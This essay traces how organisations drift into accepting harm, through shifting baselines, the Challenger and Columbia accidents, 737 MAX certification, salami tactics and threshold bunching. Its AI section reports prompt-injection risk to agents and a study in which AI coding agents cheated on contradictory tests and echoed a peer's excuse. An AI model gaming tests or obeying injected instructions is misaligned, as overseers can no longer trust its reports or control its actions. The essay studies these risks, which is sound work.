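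The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose the share of people answering yes to a question falls steadily from 55% to 45%, with surveys spread evenly over the period. Individual answers have a variance of about 0.25, because people disagree so much, while the trend contributes only 0.1² ÷ 12, or about 0.0008. The year therefore explains about 0.3% of the variation. Mastroianni and Gilbert treat roughly that figure as negligible, but it does not rule out a slow ten-point decline.

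But people perceive a larger decline than the surveys show. In another of Mastroianni and Gilbert's studies, 698 Americans rated people in 2020 half a standard deviation lower than people in 2010. If answers about the present had fallen that much over a decade, the year should explain about 2% of the variation, several times what it explains in the surveys. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that people exaggerate the decline in everyday kindness and honesty. It does not show that there has been no decline.

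Another explanation from Astral Codex Ten is that people judge the present by the standards they grew up with. Someone who learned in the 1940s that morality meant churchgoing and chastity would be right to see a decline in those. This explanation fits the finding that the decline seems to start around each person's birth, and it would mean that many respondents are not mistaken. For anyone monitoring a harm, their answers are still nearly as bad as mistaken ones, because they depend on the respondent's upbringing as well as on what happened.

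Experts may judge change no more reliably than other people. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* describes earlier findings that people who are strong in a good trait, such as being well read, tend to assume that children had it too when they were young, and so rate today's children as worse. If the same happens at work, the most skilled senior staff would be the most likely to complain about the juniors, whether or not the juniors had changed.

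### Asking about the present

People seem to forget old weather within years, yet they perceive a moral decline going back to their birth. The difference may lie partly in what the researchers measured. Moore and colleagues counted what people chose to mention, which depends on what surprises them. The pollsters asked people to compare the present with the past, and memory or changed standards could affect the answers. An organisation that waits for staff to complain about fading skills may therefore hear fewer complaints as the loss continues, while one that asks staff whether skills have declined may be told yes even if measured skills have held steady. Neither a lack of complaints nor widespread worry can establish whether a slow harm is under way, though either could be a reason to start measuring.

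It is probably better to ask people about the present, in the same words each time, and let someone else compare the answers. In the Twitter data, the heat still affected people's mood after they had stopped mentioning it. Questions about specific events should be the most reliable, since the answer to "did you have to redo a task this week?" depends less on a changing standard than the answer to "is the work good?"

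Where the organisation has to rely on judgement, it can test its reviewers as Levari and colleagues did, by showing them the same thing twice. It could keep some work from the first year with the original verdicts, then mix that work, unlabelled, into later batches. If reviewers now pass work they once failed, their standard has dropped, and a steady pass rate would mean the work has got worse.

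## How organisations come to accept warning signs

A reviewer's standard can slip without the reviewer noticing, and an organisation can come to accept warning signs even when it writes its standards down, takes measurements and has several groups check the results. NASA, the US space agency, did all of this for the Space Shuttle, yet kept flying for more than four years after its engineers first found damage to a seal whose failure could kill the crew. On January 28, 1986, the seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that led to the launch the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable.

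### Damage within the "experience base"

The shuttle's two booster rockets were made of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had not expected gas to touch the rings at all (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986), so any erosion was a fault by that standard.

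In Vaughan's account, a cycle began whenever engineers found damaged rings after a flight. Managers formally recorded the damage as a possible danger, engineers analysed it, and managers then accepted the risk based on that analysis. The next shuttle flew and came back. When engineers found damage again, they compared it with what they had accepted last time, rather than with the original expectation that there would be no damage.

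An appendix to the Presidential Commission's report sets out the damage from each flight and how managers described it at later reviews.

| Flight | What engineers found | How managers treated it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's reviews |
| February 1984 | Erosion of two primary rings, up to 0.040 inches | "Acceptable" |
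| August 1984 | Soot had got past a primary ring for the first time | "Allowable" |
| January 1985 | Soot had got past four primary rings, and heat had reached a backup ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and its backup 0.032 inches | A formal constraint on launching, which a manager then waived |
| August 1985 | Erosion of a primary ring, up to 0.064 inches | "Within experience base" |
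| October 1985 | Erosion of 0.075 inches, and soot past two other primary rings | "Within previously accepted experience" |

Erosion of the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters did not deepen steadily. The deepest erosion found in a joint between segments before Challenger was 0.053 inches, in 1981, so a chart of depth in those joints would have looked reassuring. The 0.171 inches found in 1985 was in a different joint, at the nozzle. Over those years, managers came to accept more serious kinds of damage. At first gas only eroded a primary ring, but by 1985 it was getting past primary rings and eroding a backup.

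Damage also became more common. Before each flight, engineers checked the joints for leaks by forcing in air, and over the years they raised the pressure. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and jets of hot gas came through them. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure went up. Engineers knew the check could have this effect, but they kept it because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

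By late 1985, managers were accepting damage because the shuttle had survived something as bad before, which set a limit that could only rise. Engineers had calculated a maximum possible erosion of 0.090 inches and later revised it to 0.070. The October flight's erosion of 0.075 inches exceeded the revised figure, but managers accepted it because it was well below the 0.171 inches from April.

The organisation with the skill index could do the same. Its managers might investigate each time the index hits a new low, find that nothing has gone wrong, and make that reading the new limit. If true skill were steady, noise alone would produce about three new lows in ten years. If skill fell by a point a year, there would be about nine, and the limit would almost certainly end up below 90. Each change might look minor, but counting them would give managers a fair warning of the decline.

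### Following the rules

The commission and the press had blamed managers for putting the schedule ahead of engineers' warnings. According to Psych Safety, a website about safety research, Vaughan concluded instead that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives.

The backup ring shows how managers could set a requirement aside by following procedure. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted that the backup might stop sealing once pressure bent the joint open. The joint therefore no longer met the shuttle programme's requirement for redundancy. Managers applied for a waiver, and headquarters approved it in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Years later, many of the managers still relied on the backup when they argued that erosion was tolerable.

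*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on NASA's accidents, explains why the damage did not look alarming at the time. A clean flight often followed a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage came in conditions so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur, and some happened so often that it seemed normal for the machine. Staff who had followed every procedure also believed they had done everything possible for safety. NASA did stop flights for dangers that looked clear, such as a cracked fuel duct, which is hard to explain if its managers simply did not care.

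Most of the commission's evidence fits this account, but it is an overstatement to say that nobody broke the rules. After engineers found the eroded backup ring in June 1985, the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which bars flights until someone resolves the problem or justifies going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. NASA required Marshall to report such constraints to more senior managers, but Marshall did not. Even so, an auditor checking for compliance would probably have found a few lapses in a process that mostly worked as designed.

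Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can hide the seriousness of a problem without anyone concealing it. In February 1985, Thiokol warned in an 18-page briefing that cold made gas more likely to get past the rings. The version that reached headquarters was much shorter and did not mention temperature. Challenger's joints were at 31 °F when it launched. The night before, managers considering the cold had looked only at flights with damage and seen no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that segment joints were damaged on all four flights at 63 °F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66 °F or above.

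### Foam strikes on Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the wing. Foam had been coming loose for years, possibly on every mission, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in *History As Cause* (2003). One part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, had lost foam on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Elsewhere in its report, the board described a "pattern of acceptance" that lacked sufficient engineering justification. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager said "We were comfortable with it" and expressed doubt that foam was the cause.

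NASA's reorganisation after Challenger included a new safety office, but the office lacked the direct authority over safety operations that the Presidential Commission had recommended. The Columbia accident board found in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) that inadequate concern about deviations had returned by the eve of that accident.

The board's agreement with Vaughan supports her theory less than it seems to, because she joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*. But the history of foam loss does not depend on her theory, and it closely resembles the history of the O-rings.

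### Rasmussen's model of drift

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as moving around inside a space with three edges. The organisation goes broke past one edge, staff have more work than they can manage past another, and the work becomes unsafe past the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of doing the job to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to push the work toward the unsafe edge.

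People notice costs and workload every day, but they may not learn where safe conditions end until they have passed that point. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen therefore argued that organisations in competitive industries need visible indicators of that limit.

NASA's later history fits the model, since the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before Columbia while trying to keep to its launch schedule. But the model describes opposing pressures without predicting how fast a particular organisation will drift or whether safety campaigns will hold it back.

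### Telling drift from learning

Anyone who works backwards from an accident can find a series of decisions that seem to lead to it. According to Psych Safety's summary, Rasmussen made the similar point that people never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator who compares the work with the rulebook after an accident will always find errors. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and most harmed nobody. We cannot tell from two famous disasters how dangerous it is to tolerate a deviation unless we also know how many deviations organisations tolerated without harm.

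Organisations also have to learn from success, because they cannot keep treating every surprise as an emergency. But a safe flight is only weak evidence of safety. Challenger's launch came after 24 flights without the loss of a shuttle. If the risk of losing one had been 1 in 5 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been only 0.5%, so NASA could reasonably have ruled out a risk that high. If the risk had been 1 in 20, the chance would have been 29%, too high to rule out that risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, called NASA's reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette". These probabilities also assume that every flight was equally risky, but Challenger's joints were 22 °F colder than any that had flown before.

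Some of the criticism of NASA does not depend on hindsight. In March 1984, engineers put the maximum possible O-ring erosion at 0.090 inches and cited a test in which a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed. Flights could test that prediction, and it proved wrong when engineers found 0.171 inches of erosion in June 1985.

Managers responded by raising the pressure of the leak check at the nozzle, because they had concluded that the primary ring had never sealed and that the check had missed it. This response reflected some real learning, and the flight history lists no more erosion of a backup ring before Challenger. But the astronaut Sally Ride, also on the commission, pointed out that if the calculation was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar one for the segment joints was suspect too. Managers continued the flights without settling that question, and Challenger failed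 at a segment joint.

A limit is most useful for telling drift from learning if people write it down before the results arrive, along with the reason for it and what they will do if a result exceeds it. They may still change it later, but they should be able to point to something new they have learned about how the system works, such as a test result or a successful redesign. A lack of harm so far is a much weaker reason. The burden of proof also matters. The commission found that NASA had required a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe, so uncertainty counted in favour of flying.

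Managers might first set the skill index limit at 95 because they believe that staff who score lower miss too many of the tool's mistakes. Six years later, they could justify lowering it to 90 if a trial showed that staff who score 90 catch as many mistakes as those who score 95. A lack of known serious mistakes would not be enough, since less skilled staff might be worse at noticing them.

### AI agents

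In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, models that can act through software tools. His essay, excerpted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), describes companies letting agents take consequential actions even though a model may not follow its instructions, especially if an attacker has hidden other instructions in the text it reads (a prompt injection). Usually nothing goes wrong, and the companies relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

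Rehberger's argument is an analogy, but in one respect the case for worry is stronger than it was for the shuttle. The shuttle's seals were exposed to cold weather by chance, whereas attackers search for weak software and may wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing. A year without incidents is therefore little evidence that the next year will be safe.

In September 2026, Barkett, Graham and colleagues applied a longer version of the argument to the companies that build AI, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare them with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In their view, AI companies face commercial pressure to release models, take uneventful releases as proof of safety, and largely regulate themselves. They call the paper conceptual rather than empirical, and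 concede that the same evidence could come from companies that are learning.

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test: tracking how AI companies revise their safety policies. The changes should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are normalizing deviance. The two explanations will be hard to separate when a new finding and a rival's release come in the same month.

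A related question is whether AI agents pick up excuses from each other. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 1,260 agents, in teams of three, coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. When a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", agents cheated 66.2% of the time, compared with 62.9% when the teammate was silent and 55.7% when it described reporting the problem honestly.

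There is clearer evidence that the excuse spread than that the cheating did. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal after hearing the teammate's confession, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. But each agent had at most 20 turns on one task, so Ozer and colleagues measured the influence of a single message, not whether standards loosen over months. They also studied what agents accept from each other, whereas Rehberger worries about what people accept from agents. To test his claim, researchers would need records of what companies allowed agents to do, how often staff checked the results, and what reasons managers gave each time they relaxed a rule.

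## How aircraft certification passed to Boeing step by step

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let aircraft manufacturers do more and more of the checking of their own designs. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators then published emails, dates and counts that show how the checking had passed from the FAA to Boeing.

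### From individual designees to a unit inside Boeing

Before a new aircraft model can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to confirm it. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 let the FAA appoint private individuals, known as designees, to do part of that work. A designee could work for the manufacturer, but the FAA appointed each one, assigned an adviser and rated the designee's performance. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes a former Boeing engineer who recalled that designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

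In 2005 the FAA issued a rule creating the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which goes to a company instead of to individuals. The company chooses and manages the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing had already used narrower forms of organisational delegation on an earlier aircraft, and it moved to the new system in 2009. Its unit grew to about 1,500 people, overseen by an FAA office of about 45, including 24 engineers. Boeing managers and advisers now stood between the employees acting for the FAA and the agency's own specialists. This spared the FAA many queries, but it also gave those employees fewer chances to mention a worry to the specialists.

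Congress also pushed for more delegation. In a 2012 act, it told the FAA to work with industry on complaints about certification, and the FAA set up a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee. The committee's recommendations led the FAA to plan a larger role for ODA. In a 2018 act, Congress required progress towards "full utilization" of delegation, but the FAA had already approved the 737 MAX by then, so that act cannot have contributed to the approval.

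Some manufacturers thought the new system had given them less freedom. In interviews with consultants, published by the FAA (2023), they complained about paperwork, and one said the FAA delegated less to it than before. The 737 MAX figures can't confirm or refute this, because they show how delegation grew during one project but not whether it grew from one project to the next.

### From 28 plans to 79

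The FAA and Boeing divided the certification of the 737 MAX into plans, each covering one part of the aircraft, such as the controls for the tail. According to figures that the House committee took from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020), the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans (32%) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

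The other main review, the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), gives a slightly different starting point, with the FAA initially delegating 35 of 93 plans (38%). The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process considers the later increase typical of a large project, in which the FAA hands over more work as it becomes comfortable with the design. Deciding this way is reasonable for any one plan, but it sets no obvious stopping point, because the case for handing over the fiftieth plan is much the same as the case for the forty-ninth.

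### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX had bigger engines than the model before it. Because a 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. At steep angles, this placement could pitch the nose up and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

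Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speeds and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, so Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

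| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and finds the result "catastrophic". Boeing never tells the FAA |
| June 2013 | Boeing staff agree to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the 737's speed trim system |
| December 2015 | A designee asks colleagues whether the failure of one sensor could mislead MCAS |
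| March 30, 2016 | Boeing's managers approve the stronger MCAS. About three hours later Boeing asks to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and an FAA official who does not know about the redesign agrees |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits two safety analyses that cover MCAS, and the FAA delegates the approval of both to Boeing |
| March 2017 | The FAA approves the aircraft |

According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, one reason for describing MCAS as an addition was that emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing later replied that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and had called it new, and the House committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence. But the description affected what the FAA looked at. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) recounts that the FAA concentrated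 on features it considered riskier, such as the engines and landing gear. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS stronger, but key certification engineers told the Inspector General that they did not know, so they had no reason to revisit their conclusions about the weaker version.

The limit on how far MCAS could move the tail more than quadrupled in a single redesign. A rule requiring a new review whenever such a limit doubled would have caught the change, provided that someone reported the figure to the people applying the rule. But responsibility for checking had gradually passed to Boeing, which made such a report less likely to reach an FAA engineer.

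Both committees mention that the FAA remained responsible for approving the MCAS safety analyses until late in the project. The Special Committee finds this reassuring because the FAA delegated the task only after years of design review. But the FAA did not receive the formal analyses until the last few months, when it also delegated their approval. FAA managers told the Inspector General that manufacturers often finish such documents late. If so, a regulator can remain responsible for a task for years and then delegate it just as the evidence arrives.

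### Why no step called for a fresh look

The FAA first approved the 737 in 1967 and has amended that approval for each later model instead of starting again. For an amendment, it examines what has changed since the baseline model and anything those changes affect. The baseline for the 737 MAX was the 737-800, which the FAA had approved in 1998 by the same method. Each model can therefore become the standard for the next, much as each generation of fisheries scientists in Pauly's account accepted as normal the fish stocks it first knew.

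A panel of US and foreign regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety standards. The Special Committee also noted that nobody had to assess the operational risk of the whole aircraft, and recommended paying closer attention to the combined effect of many changes over time. Boeing and the FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the 737 MAX, but none specifically on MCAS.

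Designees raised concerns inside Boeing. In 2016 one questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". It made minor adjustments and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required it to. Vaughan similarly found that NASA staff could follow procedure while a danger went unresolved. Boeing, though, put in writing a commercial reason to play down the novelty of MCAS.

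It is unclear whether treating the 737 MAX as a completely new aircraft would have helped. All the experts the Special Committee interviewed said it would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who worked on the 737 MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", since a new aircraft would have had to meet safety rules that the amendment let Boeing avoid. A new approval would also have weakened one of Boeing's motives for calling MCAS an addition, but another would have remained because airlines would still have wanted to avoid paying for simulator training.

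### Two verdicts on delegation

The House report, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, found "grossly insufficient oversight" and blamed the FAA's closeness to the company it regulated. As evidence of pressure on designees, it cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. It also cites an FAA survey in which 54% of responding certification staff thought the agency was delegating inappropriately. Only a quarter of the employees invited to take the FAA survey answered, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond.

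The Special Committee, five aviation and safety experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary, called delegation "appropriate and effective" and warned against dismantling it. The FAA had about 1,340 certification staff and 7,500 designees, so it could not have done all the work itself without a much larger budget. The committee also argued that people who work in industry every day know new technology better than long-serving regulators do, and that leaving routine work to them lets the FAA concentrate on what is new or dangerous. MCAS is a problem for this argument, because the FAA could concentrate on it only if somebody made clear that it was new and dangerous.

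The committee supported its verdict with the safety record of US airlines, whose fatality rate fell from 80.9 to 0.6 per 100 million passengers between 1996 and 2019. This is strong evidence that flying in the United States became very safe while delegation expanded. However, the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed belonged to foreign airlines, so the committee defended the system that approved them with a statistic that excludes the 346 deaths. The figures also reflect better training, technology and procedures, so they cannot show how much delegation helped or hurt.

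Although their verdicts differ, both committees accept that the FAA and Boeing largely followed the certification process. Senior House Republicans agreed, but said in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020) that the assumptions behind the process needed another look. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, but that it had let the FAA seriously misunderstand MCAS and did not make Boeing's designees independent enough. The OIG's conclusion seems the best supported. There is strong evidence against how delegation worked on the 737 MAX, but much weaker evidence that delegation in general makes aircraft less safe.

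### Taking powers back and returning them

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to approve new members of a company's ODA unit and barred managers from interfering with their work. The approval requirement restored some of the control that the FAA had given up in 2005. Under a policy the FAA issued in September 2022, companies must investigate and report any alleged interference, and unit members may speak to FAA certification officials at any time.

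Boeing's influence was still cause for concern after the crashes. To decide whether the 737 MAX could fly again, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation under a Republican chairman found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

The FAA also withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. Unlike design approval, which covers a whole model, an airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA took over issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links the withdrawal to the January 2024 blowout of a panel on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but the FAA was already issuing the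 certificates for both models by then.

That accident shows why changing who issues the certificates may not prevent production faults. The FAA was issuing them itself when Boeing delivered the aircraft at the end of October 2023 (Department of Transportation OIG, 2024). An inspection at the end of production can miss a fault that workers introduced earlier. After the accident, the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX and later sought $3.1 million in fines over this and other alleged violations (Fortune, 2025).

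In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years from June 1. It then returned Boeing's power to issue certificates for 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in two stages. From September 29, 2025, according to the FAA (2025), Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. On July 20, 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all aircraft of both types. The FAA (2026) said that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own.

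Alternating weeks allow a good comparison, because the aircraft come from the same factories at about the same time. But the announcement includes no figures, and Boeing knew the FAA was comparing them. Comparable results could also mean both sets of inspectors were missing the same faults.

Rare faults are another difficulty. Suppose the FAA and Boeing each cleared 200 aircraft, and the FAA missed a serious fault on one aircraft in 500 while Boeing missed one on one aircraft in 250. Even if every missed fault later came to light, there would be a 58% chance that Boeing's weeks looked no worse than the FAA's. The trial could therefore have ruled out a large drop in ordinary quality, but probably not a doubling of rare and dangerous mistakes.

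Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reports that the FAA will continue its inspections and audits. These matter more now that the agency no longer has its own weeks of certifying to compare with Boeing's. The organisation with the skill index could lose its comparison in a similar way by delegating the marking. Suppose an outside examiner at first marks the tests of ten equal teams. Each year the organisation lets one more team mark its own tests, and each of these teams scores itself 10 points too high. This adds one point a year to the index, offsetting a fall of one point a year in true skill.

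After ten years the index would still be about 100, although true skill had fallen to 90. Comparing the latest reading with the first would not show this decline, even though the organisation had kept its original baseline. The examiner would have to keep re-marking a few tests from every team to catch it.

### Handing checks to AI developers or AI systems

These inquiries were about aircraft, so they apply to AI only by analogy. Like the Special Committee, a regulator that let an AI developer test its own models could argue that the developer's staff know the technology better and that the regulator has too few people. The 737 MAX shows that such an arrangement can fail even when both sides follow procedure, especially if the developer decides which changes to present as new. But investigators studied this project because it failed, so it cannot show how often delegation goes wrong.

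The FAA also had powers and experience that an AI regulator may lack. It had written standards, had done the checks itself and could take that work back. Barkett and colleagues describe AI companies as largely regulating themselves. A regulator that has never done the checks has no results of its own to compare with a developer's.

The evidence for restoring Boeing's certificates is even harder to apply to AI. Inspectors check each finished aircraft because two aircraft of the same design can leave the factory in different condition. Copies of an AI model's weights are identical, so the main safety questions concern the model's design and how people use it, which the alternating weeks did not test. The FAA still takes much longer to approve a design. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the agency approved the smallest 737 MAX that August, nearly ten years after Boeing unveiled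 it.

Boeing's designees depended on the company for their pay, though some raised concerns anyway. An AI checker has no salary to lose, but it may miss the same faults as the AI system it checks, particularly if the same company trained both. An organisation could adapt the FAA's trial by having people and the AI checker examine the same items separately, then comparing what each missed. It would need to repeat the comparison on a sample of items after handing the job to the AI, because both the checker and the work could change.

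## How people keep harm just below a threshold

People who know where scrutiny begins can deliberately stay just short of it. Boeing's staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, partly because calling it new might have brought more certification work. At NASA, by contrast, nobody seems to have planned for the O-ring standard to slip. People can also stay below a threshold repeatedly, using a rule meant to stop large harms to work out how big each small harm can be.

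### Schelling's salami tactics

Salami tactics means pursuing a large gain in slices, each too small to provoke a response. People commonly credit the term to Mátyás Rákosi, the communist leader who removed Hungary's rival parties piece by piece in the late 1940s. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known analysis in *Arms and Influence* (1966), using the example of a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

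Schelling was writing about military commitments, which usually leave unclear which minor violations would bring a response. A government that would go to war over a city may not go to war over a change in the paperwork at the city's checkpoints. If it lets the change stand, the new procedure becomes the starting point for the next dispute.

Suppose each slice costs the defender x, and stopping a slice costs c. A defender who considers each slice separately will stop it only if x is greater than c, so a challenger who knows this takes slices just smaller than c. After n slices the defender has lost almost n × c, and the total can keep growing as long as there is something left to take. If c is $10 million and each slice is $9 million, the defender loses $180 million over twenty slices, because stopping any single slice would have cost $1 million more than losing it.

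The defender could add up the losses and respond once the total passes c, which here happens at the second slice. This works if a response recovers everything the challenger has taken, because the defender gets back $18 million for $10 million and the challenger can never keep more than $10 million. If a response stops only the latest slice, the defender still pays $10 million to save $9 million. The earlier losses are gone whether or not the defender responds, so counting them does not make the response worth its cost.

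The response may also deter future slices. If the defender values a loss in the next period at a fraction δ of the same loss now, an endless series of slices of $x each costs $x ÷ (1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, that is ten times the cost of a single slice, so it would be worth paying $10 million to end a series of slices above $1 million each. But deterrence works only if the challenger believes that the defender will keep responding. If both sides know which slice is the last, the defender has no reason to pay to stop it. Responding to the slice before it therefore cannot deter it, so the defender has no reason to respond to that one either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier slice.

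The threat can still work if the challenger is unsure how the defender thinks. Schelling suggested that a country that can't build a reputation for enforcing every detail of its commitments might benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable.

Slicing would also work against the organisation with the skill index. Suppose a manager who knows about the 8-point alarm wants to save money by cutting the practice that maintains unassisted skill. A single 10-point loss would set off the alarm 76% of the time, but two 5-point losses in consecutive quarters would do so only about 29% of the time, and ten 1-point losses about 6.5% of the time. Comparing the last reading with the first removes the advantage of slicing, because the total loss is 10 points in every case.

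### Split deposits and small bogs

US banks and casinos must report cash transactions above $10,000. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed $160,000 to a casino in Reno, Nevada, came back with $100,000 in cash. When he learned about the reports, he visited several banks in a limousine the casino lent him and bought a cashier's check for less than $10,000 at each. Congress had made this splitting, known as structuring, a crime in 1986. The Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove this knowledge the same year.

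Developers can divide a project in a similar way to avoid an environmental review. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which required an assessment of peat extraction only on sites of at least 50 hectares. Ireland had assessed no peat projects, although companies had mechanised and greatly intensified small-scale extraction and the bogs kept disappearing. The court held that a country using size limits must prevent developers from splitting projects to avoid assessment, and must consider the projects' cumulative effect.

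Ratzlaf clearly meant to stay below the threshold, but the Irish case did not depend on anyone keeping a site small on purpose. Some sites may have been small because the landholdings were, and the bogs were lost either way. Cases like these cannot show how common deliberate avoidance is, because investigators learn about the people who were careless or unlucky enough to be caught.

### How researchers measure bunching

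Researchers can estimate avoidance without catching anyone, by looking for bunching, which is an unusual crowd of cases just on the favourable side of a line. They count the cases in narrow bands, leave out the bands near the line, and fit a smooth curve through the rest. The curve estimates how many cases each band would have contained if nobody had cared about the line. The bunching is then:

observed cases just below the line − cases the curve predicts there

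Chinese cities once reported a daily air pollution index, and a day at 100 or below counted as a "blue sky day". National plans set targets for the share of such days, and the government used these targets to evaluate local officials. To qualify for a national environmental award, a city also needed at least 80% blue-sky days from 2003 and 85% from 2007. A city at 84% could have met the 85% requirement by moving four days from above 100 to 100 or below.

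Suppose a city reports 60 days between 96 and 100 and 10 days between 101 and 105, while the curve predicts 38 and 32. The city has reported 22 more days than predicted just below the line and 22 fewer just above it. Without the matching gap above the line, the excess below it might only mean that the curve was wrong. If the city reported 280 blue-sky days in the year, about 8% of them would be suspect, although nobody could tell which ones.

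*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) used a related test, which looks for a sudden break in the distribution at the threshold. In daily data for 2001 to 2010, it found that about half the cities had reported dubious levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). Suspicious reports were most likely on days when they were hardest to detect. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) then estimated the extent of manipulation in 111 cities. For Beijing, the estimate was 4% to 16.8% of reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

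A break at the line does not prove fraud by itself, because officials might have closed factories on days when the index was heading for 102, which would have cleaned the air a little. But false reporting probably explains much of the pattern. When China automated its monitoring, reported PM10 across 123 cities rose by an average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about a third of the average after automation. Tests for bunching would have missed some of this false reporting, because they detect small changes near the line and not a city that lowers all its readings.

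### Limits on training compute

Several governments use training compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the main limits.

| Law | Line | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that models above the line pose systemic risk, and developers must notify regulators within two weeks |
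| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Developers with revenue above $500 million have more duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The same revenue test applies |

Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

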